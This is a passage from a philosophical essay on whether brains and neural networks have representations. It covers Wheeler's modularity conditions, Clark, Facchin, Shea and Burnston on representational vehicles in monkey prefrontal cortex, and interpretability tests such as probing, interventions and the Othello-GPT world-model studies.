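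After about 15 more generations, some controllers made the robot approach the triangle but not the rectangle from all four starting positions. The best one still did so when the researchers moved the targets. It used only two of its three patches. The robot turned when the two patches were equally bright and drove straight when they differed. The patches had evolved to positions where this rule made the robot lock on to the triangle's sloping edge. If one patch is above the other, for example, a vertical edge reaches both at once as the robot turns, but a sloping edge reaches one before the other.

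No part of this controller has to identify the shape in front of the camera. The placement of the patches and the robot's own turning account for much of its success, so this is a case of non-trivial causal spread. The robot would presumably also approach other objects with a suitable sloping edge, and saying that it had mistaken them for triangles would explain little. Someone could still say that the difference in brightness represents a sloping edge, so the robot is better evidence against representations of shapes than against representations of every kind.

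Wheeler uses a later type of evolved network from Sussex, the GasNet, to illustrate what he sees as the more serious threat. Its designers took the idea from nitric oxide, a gas that some neurons release and that spreads through brain tissue without following the connections between cells. The units of a GasNet have positions on a plane and send each other ordinary signals, but some also release a simulated gas. The gas spreads to nearby units, builds up and fades, and changes how strongly those units respond to their inputs. A unit's contribution to the network's behaviour can therefore change from moment to moment, depending on its neighbours' recent activity. Clark (1998), in *Embodiment and the Philosophy of Mind*, gives a similar example in which a chemical makes two neural networks temporarily "fuse" and behave as one.

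### Continuous reciprocal causation

Wheeler adapts his definition of continuous reciprocal causation from Clark. In a system with this kind of causation, each component's causal contribution partly determines, and is partly determined by, those of large numbers of other components, and these contributions may change radically over time.

He argues that this kind of causation undermines representation by undermining modularity. As it increases, each subtask depends on more components, whose contributions vary with context, so it becomes harder to say which part does what. A system without stable parts has no modules, so it isn't homuncular, and by Wheeler's conditions it has no representations.

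Wheeler describes this loss as gradual but doesn't say how much continuous reciprocal causation is too much. A system might have both stable and unstable parts, or parts that are stable for only a few seconds. We can't tell from his conditions whether such a system has fewer representations, worse ones or none.

Mutual influence alone isn't enough for this argument. Clark compares the Watt governor to ballroom dancing and windsurfing, where each side constantly affects the other. But the governor has only a few parts, and each has a fixed function. Bechtel (1997), in *Dynamics and Decomposition*, points out that the valve always controls the steam, the flywheel always turns at some speed, and the arms always move out as that speed rises. He concludes that Watt's governor is homuncular too, although its parts don't correspond to the steps of the computational governor.

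Bechtel makes a similar point about brains. He expects their parts to influence one another, and thinks the parts have to be independent only enough for us to say what each one does. He cites a 1991 map of the macaque's visual system with 32 regions and roughly 300 sets of connections between them, about a third of the possible number. Most of these connections run in both directions, yet researchers still think different regions do different jobs, such as processing colour, shape or movement.

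This is a good answer to anyone who infers from heavy feedback alone that a brain has no separate parts, but it is less effective against the second clause of Wheeler's definition. A region could help process colour in one situation and do something quite different in another, and a map of its connections wouldn't show the change.

Wheeler's argument therefore applies only if the parts of a system keep changing their roles, and it takes experiments to find out whether the parts of a brain do. In *Two threats to representation*, Wheeler discusses the "empirical bet" that biological nervous systems won't turn out to work this way. The same condition applies to a transformer, whose parts might or might not keep their roles from one input to the next.

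### Gallagher's objections to minimal representations

In place of minimal representations, Gallagher wants to explain action through self-organising systems with continuous reciprocal causation. Wheeler counts six properties that, according to Gallagher, minimal representations lack, and responds to each:

| Property | Wheeler's response |
|---|---|
| Wholly internal | Defends a qualified version: nearly all minimal representations are in the brain, although behaviour also depends on the body and the surroundings |
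| Discrete, identifiable and lasting | Defends it: some are temporary, but a robot can also store them for later use |
| Passive | Concedes that they lack it |
| Decoupleable (able to become active without the usual stimulus) | Sets it aside, but denies that minimal representations need it |
| Strongly instructional (fully determining the behaviour) | Concedes that they lack it |
| Homuncular | Defends it as necessary for representation |

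The two concessions require little change to Wheeler's view. He had never required a representation to fix every detail of an animal's behaviour, and his action-oriented representations are supposed to help control action, so there is no reason for them to be passive. He is less sure about decoupleability, whose relationship to representation, he writes, "seems to get murkier every time I think about it". This uncertainty is awkward because the most obvious examples of representation include thoughts about things that aren't there.

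On homuncularity, Wheeler thinks Gallagher has confused having modules with working off-line. Someone on a bus planning tactics for a squash match is thinking off-line, disengaged from what they are seeing and doing. Such thinking requires states that can become active without their usual stimulus, but the fly robot shows that a modular system doesn't need them.

The remaining disagreement is about whether continuous reciprocal causation underlies all real-time action or, as Wheeler thinks, only some of it. Wheeler accepts that it could make an animal's behaviour flexible on a large scale, but he doubts that it could explain by itself how an animal responds to what is relevant in its situation. Mutual influence among a system's parts may allow its behaviour to change in many ways without explaining why it changes in a suitable way. Wheeler proposes that animals have many special-purpose mechanisms,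 each built for a particular context, and that continuous reciprocal causation handles the transitions between them. Only some of these mechanisms contain representations; the cricket's, for example, does not.

This is more a doubt than an argument, since Wheeler doesn't show that continuous reciprocal causation couldn't explain relevance. His own picture also gives it a large role. A cricket following a mate's song may have to escape from a predator. Neither the mechanism for following the song nor the one for escaping has to determine which context the cricket is in, but the cricket still has to switch between them at the right moment. If continuous reciprocal causation handles the switch, as Wheeler suggests, then part of the animal's sensitivity to relevance comes from a process without representations.

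Gallagher (2024), in *Intentions and Representations*, raises a more general doubt about representations in the brain. If a neural pattern varies with something in the environment and is physically connected to it, even indirectly, he thinks we can explain the pattern through that causal connection without giving it any content. He asks whether calling the pattern a representation describes the system itself or only an observer's interpretation of it. This is a fair question about any state we know only through its correlations, including the activations of a neural network. His causal explanation is hardest to apply when the pattern becomes active while the thing it supposedly stands for is absent.

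### Absent and abstract targets

Clark and Josefa Toribio had centred their reply to van Gelder and the roboticists on this difficulty. In *Doing without Representing?* (1994), they accepted that some systems manage without representations but objected to generalising from them. The governor is always connected to the engine, and a simple robot can usually look again at whatever it needs to respond to.

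Clark and Toribio called a problem "representation-hungry" if its target, the thing the agent must think about or respond to, is absent or abstract. An absent target gives the agent no signal to rely on. Facchin, in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, gives the example of buying beans for tomorrow morning's coffee. An abstract target does give signals, but they are too varied or noisy for the agent to rely on directly. The pope's belongings are abstract in this sense, because his ring and his robes share no look that marks them as his.

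Clark and Toribio's own example was a macaque that avoids fighting with monkeys it has seen grooming a high-ranking female, who often supports her groomers in fights. The macaque keeps doing this long after the grooming has stopped, which suggests that it has stored what it saw and knows something about the group's hierarchy. Clark and Toribio argued that nobody had yet explained such behaviour without representations, so it was too early to reject representations in general. They didn't claim that the behaviour would be impossible without them.

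Kirchhoff (2011), in *Anti-representationalism*, also finds the link between the examples and the general conclusion too weak. He adds that we need the concept of representation to distinguish autonomous behaviour from behaviour that merely reacts to the situation. This is a reason to keep the concept, but we can't use it to determine which animals have representations. An opponent could try to draw the same distinction another way, for instance by how much an animal's past experience affects what it does.

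Clark notes that nobody denies that people represent absent friends or possible futures, in the sense that they think about them. The dispute is over whether they do so by means of inner representations. Clark regards the claim that they do as an empirical one that could turn out to be false.

Facchin, who rejects inner representations himself, has tried to show that the challenge doesn't arise. An agent must represent an absent or abstract target only if its surroundings don't provide the information in some other way, and Facchin argues that they usually do. A tourist who has never been to Milan can't see its cathedral from Malpensa airport, about 60 kilometres away, but she can get there by following signs, asking people and checking her phone. Bartenders line up glasses in the order of the drinks they have to make. Some wasps leave chemical marks on the places they have visited, so they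 don't have to remember them.

He answers the macaque example in a similar way. Monkeys that groom each other tend to stay close together, and dominant monkeys often show their rank visibly. A macaque could therefore learn to associate the groomer with the powerful female just by seeing them together. This might explain the behaviour without an inner picture of the hierarchy. But the macaque has to retain the association when the two monkeys are apart, and he would need a further argument to show that the state retaining it isn't a representation.

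One of Facchin's examples is an artificial neural network from 1988 that distinguishes mines from rocks by their sonar echoes. No single characteristic of the echo gives the answer, so the target counts as abstract. Facchin follows the common view that a network's representations are patterns of activity in its middle layers, and since this network has no layer between its inputs and outputs, he concludes that it has no representations. He doesn't count its connections as representations either, because they stay fixed while it runs and each contributes to many answers. The example shows that a very simple calculation can identify a target that seems abstract to us. It gives no comparable reason to deny representations to a network with many layers, which does have patterns of activity between input and output.

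Facchin has shown that information about absent things is often available nearby, but to use it the tourist also has to understand the signs, ignore those for other places, and keep wanting to see the cathedral throughout the journey. Facchin replies that he is disputing only whether the information is available, not trying to explain how she uses it. That limits what he can conclude, because Clark and Toribio wanted an explanation of the behaviour.

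He also argues that their challenge has already been met if we accept what defenders of representations usually say about perception. Many of them hold that the image on the retina is ambiguous. A ball, for example, casts the same image as one twice as wide and twice as far away. By this standard, almost everything we see is an abstract target, so a robot that sees and moves without representations has solved a representation-hungry problem. But a robot can succeed without resolving the ambiguity. The Sussex robot responded to a difference in brightness and never had to work out the triangle's size or distance. Defenders can accept this result and still say that animals need representations when they do have to work out such things.

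Facchin treats dreaming as an exception, because people usually think in surroundings full of information. But exceptions are enough for Clark and Toribio's argument, since they objected only to the claim that no thinking involves inner representations. Anyone who makes that claim still has to explain how a person can lie awake in a dark room and plan the next day's journey.

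## The argument that representations need no separate parts

Someone can accept that planning tomorrow's journey takes inner representations without expecting each one to have its own piece of brain. The same thousands of neurons might together represent the station, the departure time and the weather, with no neuron devoted to any one of these. On this middle position, representations are real, but their vehicles can be patterns across a population of neurons.

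### Relations that a system can use

Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) starts with what an organism or machine achieves in its surroundings. A rat that once found food somewhere can get back there from many starting points, and it keeps going back because it finds food there. Getting there is one of the rat's task functions, which are outcomes that a system produces reliably in varied conditions and that evolution, learning, the organism's own survival or a designer has made it produce.

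Inner states help with a task when they stand in what Shea calls exploitable relations to the world. One such relation is correlation. A state F of one thing carries information about a state G of another if it changes the probability of G:

P(G | F) ≠ P(G)

To be exploitable, the correlation must also hold for a single underlying reason, so that it carries over to new cases. The other relation is a match in structure. Rats have neurons called place cells, each of which fires when the rat is in a particular location. Cells for neighbouring locations tend to activate one another even when the rat is resting. Shea thinks the rat uses these links to plan a short route.

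Because correlations are everywhere, he counts a correlation as representation only if it directly explains how the system performs its task. He imagines a toy vehicle that has to reach a charger somewhere along a line. One component, r, correlates with the vehicle's position, and another, t, with the charger's. A third calculates t − r, and a fourth uses the result to set the speed. If a lamp stands at one end of the line, r also correlates with the brightness of the light. But that correlation helps to explain the vehicle's success only because brightness correlates with position, so r represents position and not brightness.

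The processing must also make sense given these contents, as subtracting one position from another does here. Shea calls such a series of steps an algorithm. He thinks there is a fact about which algorithm a system uses, because the steps must correspond to causes inside it. Which algorithm it uses affects how mistakes spread. If r is wrong, the calculated distance and speed will be too, but t can still be right. Unlike Wheeler, Shea doesn't require a dedicated consumer for each representation.

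### One part for each content

Burnston, in *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience*, accepts task functions, exploitable relations and the need for real physical vehicles. He rejects a further assumption, which he finds in Shea and in much of neuroscience and calls algorithmic homuncularism. It has two commitments:

- Injective mapping: each content in the algorithm has its own vehicle, a part distinct from the vehicles of the other contents.
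- Causal isomorphism: each step of the algorithm corresponds to a particular causal relation between those parts.

The toy vehicle satisfies both, since r, t and the calculated distance belong to separate components and the first two determine the third.

It is less clear that Shea accepts injective mapping in general. He says that an explanatory algorithm will usually have "different contents at different stages". But he also says that a pattern of firing spread across a layer of the cortex can be a vehicle, and that the relative timing of two rhythms, one for each leg, could be one too. So his vehicles don't have to be separate pieces of tissue, and the criticism applies better to his stages.

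### Neurons that respond to several things

Neuroscientists have usually decided what a neuron represents by finding the variable that best predicts its firing rate. This is difficult when a neuron has mixed selectivity, meaning its firing depends on several variables at once. According to Burnston, such neurons are widespread in frontal and perceptual cortex and also occur below the cortex.

Mixed selectivity can be useful because it helps a population of neurons distinguish combinations of circumstances. But Enel, Procyk and colleagues (2016), in *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex*, point out that it also arises readily in networks with random connections. Its presence alone therefore does not show that learning has organised a population for a task.

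Suppose that two neurons both respond to the direction and the colour of some moving dots, with these firing rates in spikes per second:

| Dots | Neuron A | Neuron B | A + B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving right, red | 28 | 24 | 52 | 4 |
| Moving right, green | 24 | 28 | 52 | −4 |
| Moving left, red | 16 | 12 | 28 | 4 |
| Moving left, green | 12 | 16 | 28 | −4 |

The sum of the two neurons' firing rates depends only on motion and the difference only on colour, though neither neuron is dedicated to motion or to colour.

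We can plot the four cases, like the activations of a network's layer, as points in a state space, which is a graph with one axis for each neuron. The population's activity over a second or so traces a path through this space. Principal components analysis finds the direction in which the points are most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. In the example, each neuron's rate has a variance of 40, and the covariance between them is 32. The first component is the direction in which both rates rise together, with variance 40 + 32 = 72. The second is the direction in which one rises as the other falls, with variance 40 − 32 = 8. They account for 90% and 10% of the total variance, and here they happen to match motion and colour.

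In real data, the components usually mix variables such as colour and motion, because the method uses no information about them. Linear discriminant analysis, by contrast, uses the researcher's labels for the recordings to find the directions that best separate the labelled groups.

### Choosing between rewards

Burnston's first case study is about how monkeys choose between rewards. Economists often describe choice as a two-stage process in which we value each option and then compare the values. Some neuroscientists have proposed that different cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, carry out these stages. On their model, some cells represent the value of each option, and others use these values to compute the chosen value, the value of whichever option the monkey picks.

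Hunt, Behrens and colleagues (2015), in *Capturing the temporal evolution of choice across prefrontal cortex*, recorded from this region and two others while four macaques chose between pairs of pictures. Each picture stood for a certain amount of juice and a certain amount of effort or delay needed to get it. The researchers measured the firing of single neurons and the local field potential, a voltage that reflects the summed activity of many cells. They applied principal components analysis to the shape of this voltage over each trial. The first component captured the size of the response, and the second captured how early it peaked. The response peaked earlier when the monkey chose something more valuable.

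A neuron can appear to represent chosen value because its firing rises faster on some trials than on others. Its firing might always climb steadily from zero to 60 spikes per second, but take 600 milliseconds when the chosen option is good and 1,200 when it is poor. After 300 milliseconds, it would be firing at 30 spikes per second in the first case and 15 in the second. Its rate would correlate with chosen value, although no part of the brain had to compute that value. When Hunt and colleagues took the two components into account, chosen value explained significantly less of the neurons' firing. The monkey's chosen action and the difference in value between the left and right options each explained as much as before.

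Burnston infers that chosen value is a by-product of the whole population's movement towards a decision, not a separate stage. He somewhat overstates the finding when he writes that the second component explained away the effect of chosen value. Hunt and colleagues found that it only reduced the effect, and that the first component reduced it more. The population also isn't uniform, since neurons differ a good deal in how strongly they correlate with chosen value. *Autocorrelation structure at rest predicts value correlates of single neurons* (Cavanagh, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) traces this variation to differences in the timescale of each neuron's activity at rest.

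Shea could accept the by-product explanation. If the correlation with chosen value doesn't help to explain how the monkey chooses, then by his own test it doesn't count as content. The study would then be evidence against one proposed algorithm, but another might still fit.

Burnston therefore adds a study by Rich and Wallis, who taught monkeys the values of four pictures and then let them choose between two at a time. Using linear discriminant analysis, they found that the orbitofrontal population alternated between a pattern for one option and a pattern for the other. It switched more often when the values were close, and the monkeys took longer to choose when it switched more. Burnston takes this to show that the comparison continues until the monkey chooses and isn't a separate stage.

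That is good evidence against a single comparison stage. But the study also seems to show different contents at successive moments, which is a kind of division in time. An algorithm that considered each option in turn until it selected one would have similar steps, even if the same neurons carried out all of them.

### Colour and motion

The second case is harder to divide into parts. Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, trained two macaques to judge either the main direction or the main colour of a cloud of red and green dots, some of which moved together to the left or right. A cue indicated which to judge, and the monkey answered by looking at one of two targets. The researchers recorded neural activity in and around the frontal eye field, a part of the prefrontal cortex that helps control eye movements.

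Mante and colleagues found no sign that the brain filters out colour before it reaches this region when only motion matters. Most neurons responded to some mixture of motion, colour, the cue and the coming choice. The researchers combined 388 recordings of single neurons with 1,014 of small groups, and kept the first 12 principal components. They then used regression to find four axes at right angles within these components, one for each variable. When the monkey was judging motion, the motion of the dots moved the population's state along the choice axis. The dots' colour also changed the state, but did little to move it towards either choice. When the monkey was judging colour, the reverse was true.

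To see how this could work, the researchers trained an artificial recurrent network, in which units feed their outputs back to one another, to do the same task. The trained network had a row of states where its activity could settle, called a line attractor, with one choice at each end. After a brief pulse of the irrelevant feature, the activity returned to where it had been on the line. A pulse of the relevant feature left it further along. In simplified form:

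movement along the line = s₁ × motion + s₂ × colour

The cue in effect sets s₁ to 1 and s₂ to 0 when motion matters, and does the reverse when colour matters. Mante and colleagues call the full-network version of this pair the selection vector.

The evidence about the monkeys themselves is more limited. The researchers recorded most of the neurons in different sessions, so the paths through state space combine average responses from many days. In one monkey, they also couldn't separate the population's response to colour from its response to the coming choice.

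Shea discusses this experiment himself, setting aside the gradual build-up of evidence and describing the system as having two vehicles. One represents which feature will earn a reward, and the other varies along two dimensions, one for the main colour and one for the main direction. A further step uses both vehicles to select an eye movement. He thinks treating them as a single vehicle would obscure how the monkey manages the task.

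### How many vehicles?

Burnston replies that this division is arbitrary. We could just as well say that colour and motion each have a vehicle, or that there is one vehicle with three dimensions, including the cue. Since the neurons respond to mixtures, we can't choose between these divisions by pointing to separate groups of cells. He thinks we can't separate the vehicles by stages either, because every point in the state space has a position on all four axes, so one content is never present while the others are absent.

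The point about neurons is strong. Mante and colleagues did find some that responded to only one variable, but these lay on a continuum that included nearly every mixture, rather than in a separate cluster. Burnston also argues that the variables can be told apart only by analysing the whole population. This is weaker support, because the same analysis of the voltages in a digital heating controller could produce components that mixed its memory with its display, even though the two are separate parts.

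The argument about time proves too much. The controller's memory always holds some number, even before the sensor has taken a reading, but that number doesn't yet represent the room's temperature. Similarly, a neural population can be at the middle of the choice axis when the dots appear without representing a choice. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, also found that prefrontal activity first builds up in a roughly straight line and later rotates. These phases show that the process changes over time, though they may not be steps in an algorithm.

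It is also uncertain where the relevant feature is selected. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) fitted models to prefrontal responses and found two mechanisms that accounted for them equally well. In one, the cue changes how the prefrontal neurons affect each other. In the other, it slightly changes the inputs they receive. The second would put part of the selection at an earlier stage, which would fit Shea's view better. He can say there is a fact about which mechanism the monkeys use, even though the models don't reveal it.

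Burnston's view still allows the population to have representations. On his definition, a neural system has distinct vehicles for several contents if variations in those contents have distinct effects on its dynamics, and these effects lead it to fulfil a task function. The same neurons can take part in every vehicle. In the two-neuron example, a change of colour moves the state along one diagonal of the graph, and a change of direction moves it along the other. The activity can also correlate with quantities in an algorithm without separate parts carrying out the steps, which he calls algorithmic coherence.

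This definition fits the first monkey well but the second less well, since the second could judge colour even though colour had no clearly separate effect on the recorded activity. Perhaps the vehicle for colour was somewhere else, or the activity already represented which choice the colour favoured. Burnston also accepts that his vehicles depend closely on what happens in the environment, and that his view may support only a limited realism about representation. So far, his view does little to explain how someone can plan a journey in the dark.

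### Whether a direction can be a module

Wheeler requires modules that we can identify on different occasions and that have their own causal roles. Directions in state space do well on the first requirement. Mante and colleagues estimated their axes and paths twice, from separate sets of trials, and the average responses in one set explained 94% of the variance in the other.

A direction can also have its own causal role. If one cell adds the firing rates of neurons A and B and another subtracts B's rate from A's, the first will respond only to motion and the second only to colour, although both get their signals from the same two neurons. But there are infinitely many directions, including 2A − B, and most have no particular effect on anything. Finding a direction in the recordings therefore doesn't prove that anything uses it, any more than a successful probe does.

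Even a direction with a causal role isn't quite a module in Wheeler's sense, because it doesn't perform a subtask. His modules produce and use representations, and a direction is more like a message passed between them. He can therefore give up injective mapping without giving up modularity. For example, the heating controller could store the sum of temperature and humidity in one place and the difference in another. Neither place would hold the temperature by itself, but the sensor circuits would still produce the code and the other routines would still use it.

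The failure of causal isomorphism is more serious for Wheeler. In the artificial network, the same units hold the evidence, select the relevant part and add it up. Mante and colleagues describe selection and integration as two aspects of one process, so neither has its own module inside the network. Wheeler could treat the whole population as one module that receives signals from visual areas and sends signals to the areas that move the eyes, just as he once suggested treating a whole neural network as a single homunculus.

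Burnston anticipates a move of this kind and makes two objections. The first, which seems right, is that it leaves much of the interesting work inside a part that the theory doesn't explain. The second is that mixed selectivity is so common that larger areas may not divide up any better. But areas full of neurons with mixed selectivity can still do different jobs. Hunt and colleagues found that only one of the three regions they studied, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, went from tracking the difference in value between left and right to tracking the chosen action. Towards the end of a choice, activity in the orbitofrontal cortex explained more of that region's firing when the drawback was a delay, and activity in the anterior cingulate cortex explained more when the drawback was effort.

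The condition is therefore false if it means that every content or every step needs its own part, but it may be true if modules can be large and contents can share neurons. It is unclear whether a recurrent population can be a producer at one moment and a consumer of its own activity at the next. If it can, Wheeler could find representations inside the population, with the same neurons serving as producer and consumer. His definitions don't rule this out, though such a population would lack much of what the word "module" suggests.

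### Whether the little people explain anything

In *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, Figdor objects to homunculi for a different reason. Figdor thinks Dennett and Lycan did not need to require that the parts have different and simpler capacities than the whole, and that homunculi are "idle posits", like the preformed little men once thought to exist in embryos.

Scientists often ascribe the same capacity to a thing and to its parts. A piano string vibrates partly because its molecules vibrate, and nobody thinks this explanation is empty. In psychology, Sutton and Barto's model of learning from rewards ascribes prediction to whole animals, and they suggested that the model might also apply to groups of neurons. Figdor accepts that such an explanation is incomplete until we know what prediction is, but denies that it is circular.

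Her argument succeeds against the rule that the parts must be less clever. It is much weaker against Wheeler's requirement that a system divide into communicating parts with well-defined subtasks, since one of those parts could make predictions. But it does weaken one motive for his hierarchy of ever simpler subtasks.

Figdor would remove the mystery with mathematics instead. We know what it takes for something to rotate because we have equations for rotation, and they apply to planets and atomic nuclei alike. Psychologists now have similar models of mental capacities, such as the drift-diffusion model of choosing between two options. In its simplest form, a quantity x changes by

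dx = v dt + noise

until it reaches an upper or lower limit, each of which stands for one of the options. Here v is the average strength of the evidence. This can explain why weak evidence leads to slower choices and more mistakes without positing any little people. But the equation is the same whether x is evidence that the dots are moving left or a growing readiness to look left, so fitting it to a group of neurons wouldn't tell us what their activity represents.

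## The tests used in interpretability: information, use and error

Researchers can read all of an artificial network's activations and change any of them, which nobody can do with a monkey's neurons. They have used this access to develop tests of representation that don't require modules. Harding sets out such tests in detail. On her account, a network's activations represent a property of its inputs if they carry information about it, if the network uses this information to perform its task, and if the activations could misrepresent the property. She offers these conditions as building blocks that many theories of representation share, not as a complete theory.

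### Harding's three conditions

Harding divides a network in two at some layer. The first part turns an input into a vector of activations, h, and the second turns h into an output. The two parts resemble Wheeler's producer and consumer, but the researcher can divide the network at any layer, and neither part needs a well-defined subtask.

Suppose the property Z is whether a word is a noun or a verb. The information condition requires high mutual information between Z and h. This is hard to calculate directly for a large network, but a probe gives a lower limit. For each word, the probe assigns a probability to each label, and its loss is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct one. On average, the loss can't be lower than H(Z | h), the uncertainty about Z that remains for someone who knows the activations. Therefore:

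I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − loss

If nouns and verbs are equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe that always gives the correct label a probability of 90% has a loss of about 0.15 bits, so the activations carry at least 0.85 bits of information about the part of speech. In practice, Harding counts the condition as met if some probe has a low enough loss on inputs it wasn't trained on.

Testing for use takes an intervention. The researcher replaces h with a new vector, a(h), that carries less information about Z but is otherwise unchanged:

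H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)) for every plausible probe g for Z

D(k(h) ‖ k(a(h))) ≈ 0 for every plausible probe k for another property

The first line requires the probes for Z to become less certain. The second requires the probes for other properties to give nearly the same predictions as before, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. If the change makes the network's output worse in the expected way, the network was using the information about Z.

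Harding illustrates the phrase "in the expected way" with a model continuing "the man with the children". At first it gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing information about whether the subject is singular makes these 50% each, the model was using that information. If the removal instead leads it to give "was" 99% and "were" 1%, its output may be worse, but it still treats the subject as singular.

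Harding requires many probes because the later layers contain no explicit "noun" or "verb" label for a researcher to edit. The probes stand in for the ways those layers might extract the information. She suggests that a plausible probe should be no larger than necessary and should be linear, meaning that it relies on weighted sums of the activations. She treats both requirements as provisional and leaves open exactly which probes are plausible.

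Her test for error uses a different intervention, one that moves the probes' predictions towards the truth. If p gives the true label a probability of 1, the altered activations must satisfy

D(p ‖ g(a(h))) < D(p ‖ g(h))

for every plausible probe g for Z, again without affecting the other properties. If the output improves in the expected way, the original activations misrepresented Z. Recall BERT's mistaken verdict on "John danced waltzes across the room". If the model took "waltzes" for a verb, then moving the activations towards "noun" should make it more likely to judge the sentence grammatical.

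An improvement on that sentence alone would be weak evidence, since the change might make BERT more likely to accept any sentence. A researcher could check this by making the same change with "John waltzes across the room", where "waltzes" really is a verb. BERT should then be less likely to accept the sentence.

Yetman objects that Harding ties representation to a task, so the same activations might represent a property in one task but not in another. This makes claims about representation less general. That matters little to someone explaining a particular mistake, but a claim that a model represents nouns in general would need evidence from many tasks.

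Yetman also doesn't require the possibility of error, and points out that a mostly inaccurate representation can support reliable success. For example, a rabbit that treats every moving shadow as a hawk is usually wrong, but may live longer than a more accurate rabbit. Harding's experiment would miss such errors, because correcting them wouldn't improve performance. That is a reason to doubt the experiment as a general test for error, but the rabbit is still wrong about the shadows. Harding says only that misrepresentation typically makes performance worse.

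Real experiments only approximate her interventions. In one common method, researchers train a linear probe to detect a property, remove the part of the activations that the probe relies on, and repeat with a new probe until no linear probe succeeds. In the paper that introduced the method, a non-linear probe could still recover the property. The method can also remove too much, because different properties may depend on overlapping directions, as they must when there are more properties than dimensions.

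Another method is to patch in activations from a second sentence that differs only in the property of interest. This can be a good test of use where such pairs exist, but it is a poor test of error because the experimenter has to assume that the network represented the second sentence correctly.

### Why a successful probe isn't enough

Much early research relied on probes without interventions. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes the strong form of the assumption behind this research, that a model represents a property if and only if a probe can consistently predict the property from the model's activations. Comparisons of how well probes did at different layers of BERT led to an influential argument that the model recognises surface features first, then syntax, then meaning, in the same order as older language-processing software. But the network may not use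 information in the order in which probes can find it.

A probe can also succeed partly by learning the task itself, rather than by relying on information already in the network. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this with a "control task". As Harding describes it, the researcher shuffles the labels among the types of input. "Dog" might always get the label "verb", for example, and "run" the label "adjective". Because these pairings follow no rule, a probe can learn them only by memorising them. If the same kind of probe does well on this task, it can memorise labels, so its success with real parts of speech is less informative about the network. Harding adds that the network's later layers presumably don't use a memorised list to identify parts of speech, so such a probe is a poor stand-in for those layers.

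Even when a probe passes its control task, that doesn't establish that the network uses the information the probe finds. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes could reliably recover linguistic properties even when the models couldn't have used them for their task. In an artificial case, networks encoded a property that the researchers had added to the data as random noise.

Chalmers (2025) similarly points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that probing relies more on information than on use. This matters for his own project, which is to find out what an AI system believes and wants. He notes that believing a war has broken out is very different from having war as a goal. A probe might detect information about war in both cases, so to tell them apart we would have to know what the system does with that information.

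In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that between 2016 and 2019 probing produced a rich catalogue of information present in networks. They think researchers still need to be careful about what they conclude from its presence.

### A network that plays Othello

In 2022, Kenneth Li and several co-authors combined probes with interventions to study Othello-GPT, a model they had trained to predict legal next moves in Othello. They trained it only on lists of squares, without the rules or a picture of the board. Whether a move is legal depends on the colours of the discs, which keep changing because a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own turns them all over.

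Partway through a game, the probes predicted whether each of the 64 squares was empty, black or white. To test whether the network used this information, the researchers adjusted the activations until a probe predicted a different state for a chosen square. They then ran the later layers on the adjusted activations and checked which moves the network predicted.

An opening position shows what such a test looks for. With the usual starting arrangement, suppose that Black plays on d3. White then has three legal replies, c3, e3 and c5. If the black disc on d5 were white instead, c5 would no longer be legal, but d2 and f3 would be, so White would have four legal moves:

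| Disc on d5 | White's legal moves |
|---|---|
| Black (actual) | c3, e3, c5 |
| White (altered) | c3, e3, d2, f3 |

The record of the game is the same in both cases. If the network relies on an inner record of the board, changing only the network's activations should make it drop c5 from its predicted moves and add d2 and f3. Li and his co-authors found that the predicted moves generally changed to fit the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced that board.

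This is much better evidence than a successful probe, because it shows that the later layers use the information about the board that the activations carry. The experiment also bears on error, since after the change the network treats a black disc as white and predicts the moves that would follow if it were. But to explain a mistake the network makes without intervention, a researcher would have to correct the relevant square in the activations and see whether the mistake disappears.

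The original study relied on non-linear probes because linear probes were much worse at distinguishing black discs from white. In 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that linear probes work well if they predict whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Because the players take turns, a direction that means "mine" picks out black discs on one move and white discs on the next. The researchers could then change the network's moves by adding a vector to its activations.

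This result changed the account of both what the network represents and how. Like the fly robot's map of obstacles, the network's record of the world is relative to whoever is about to act. The earlier probes could predict black and white, but they had to convert "mine" and "theirs" into colours themselves.

The network's record of the board explains only part of its play. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, report that closer studies found it also relies on various brittle heuristics. Accurate predictions alone are therefore not evidence that the network used its record of the board to make them.

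### What counts as a world model

Li and colleagues propose a definition of a world model that is meant to cover such cases without including trivial ones. They deliberately don't base it on how well a system performs. A program could play noughts and crosses perfectly by looking up every sequence of moves in a table, and they think it would be unhelpful to say that this program had a model of the game.

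Their definition compares two routes from the world to a simplified description of it:

g(f(α(w))) = φ(w)

Here w is the state of the world and α(w) is the network's input. f is the network's calculation up to some layer, and g is a simple function that computes a description of the world from the activations at that layer. The function φ computes the same kind of description directly from w. In the Othello case, w is a game in progress, α(w) is the list of moves, g is the probe and φ(w) is the position on the board. The network contains a world model if applying f and then g to α(w) gives the same description as φ(w).

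Without limits on g and φ, this definition would be empty, because one could choose any g and define φ as whatever g produced. Li and colleagues therefore require both functions to come from classes that the researcher has fixed in advance. The class for g might be the linear functions, or the functions that read a single unit. The class for φ might be the judgments that a person can readily make, such as whether a review is positive.

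They count a world model as learned only if no equally simple function could read it straight from the input. Statistics about which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of some facts about the world, such as which city is the capital of which country. Finding a linear map of the world inside a language model therefore doesn't prove that the network worked it out. In Othello, a simple sum over the list of moves gives the occupied squares. The colours of the discs are much harder to get from the list, so finding them in a network is better evidence of learning than finding the occupied squares.

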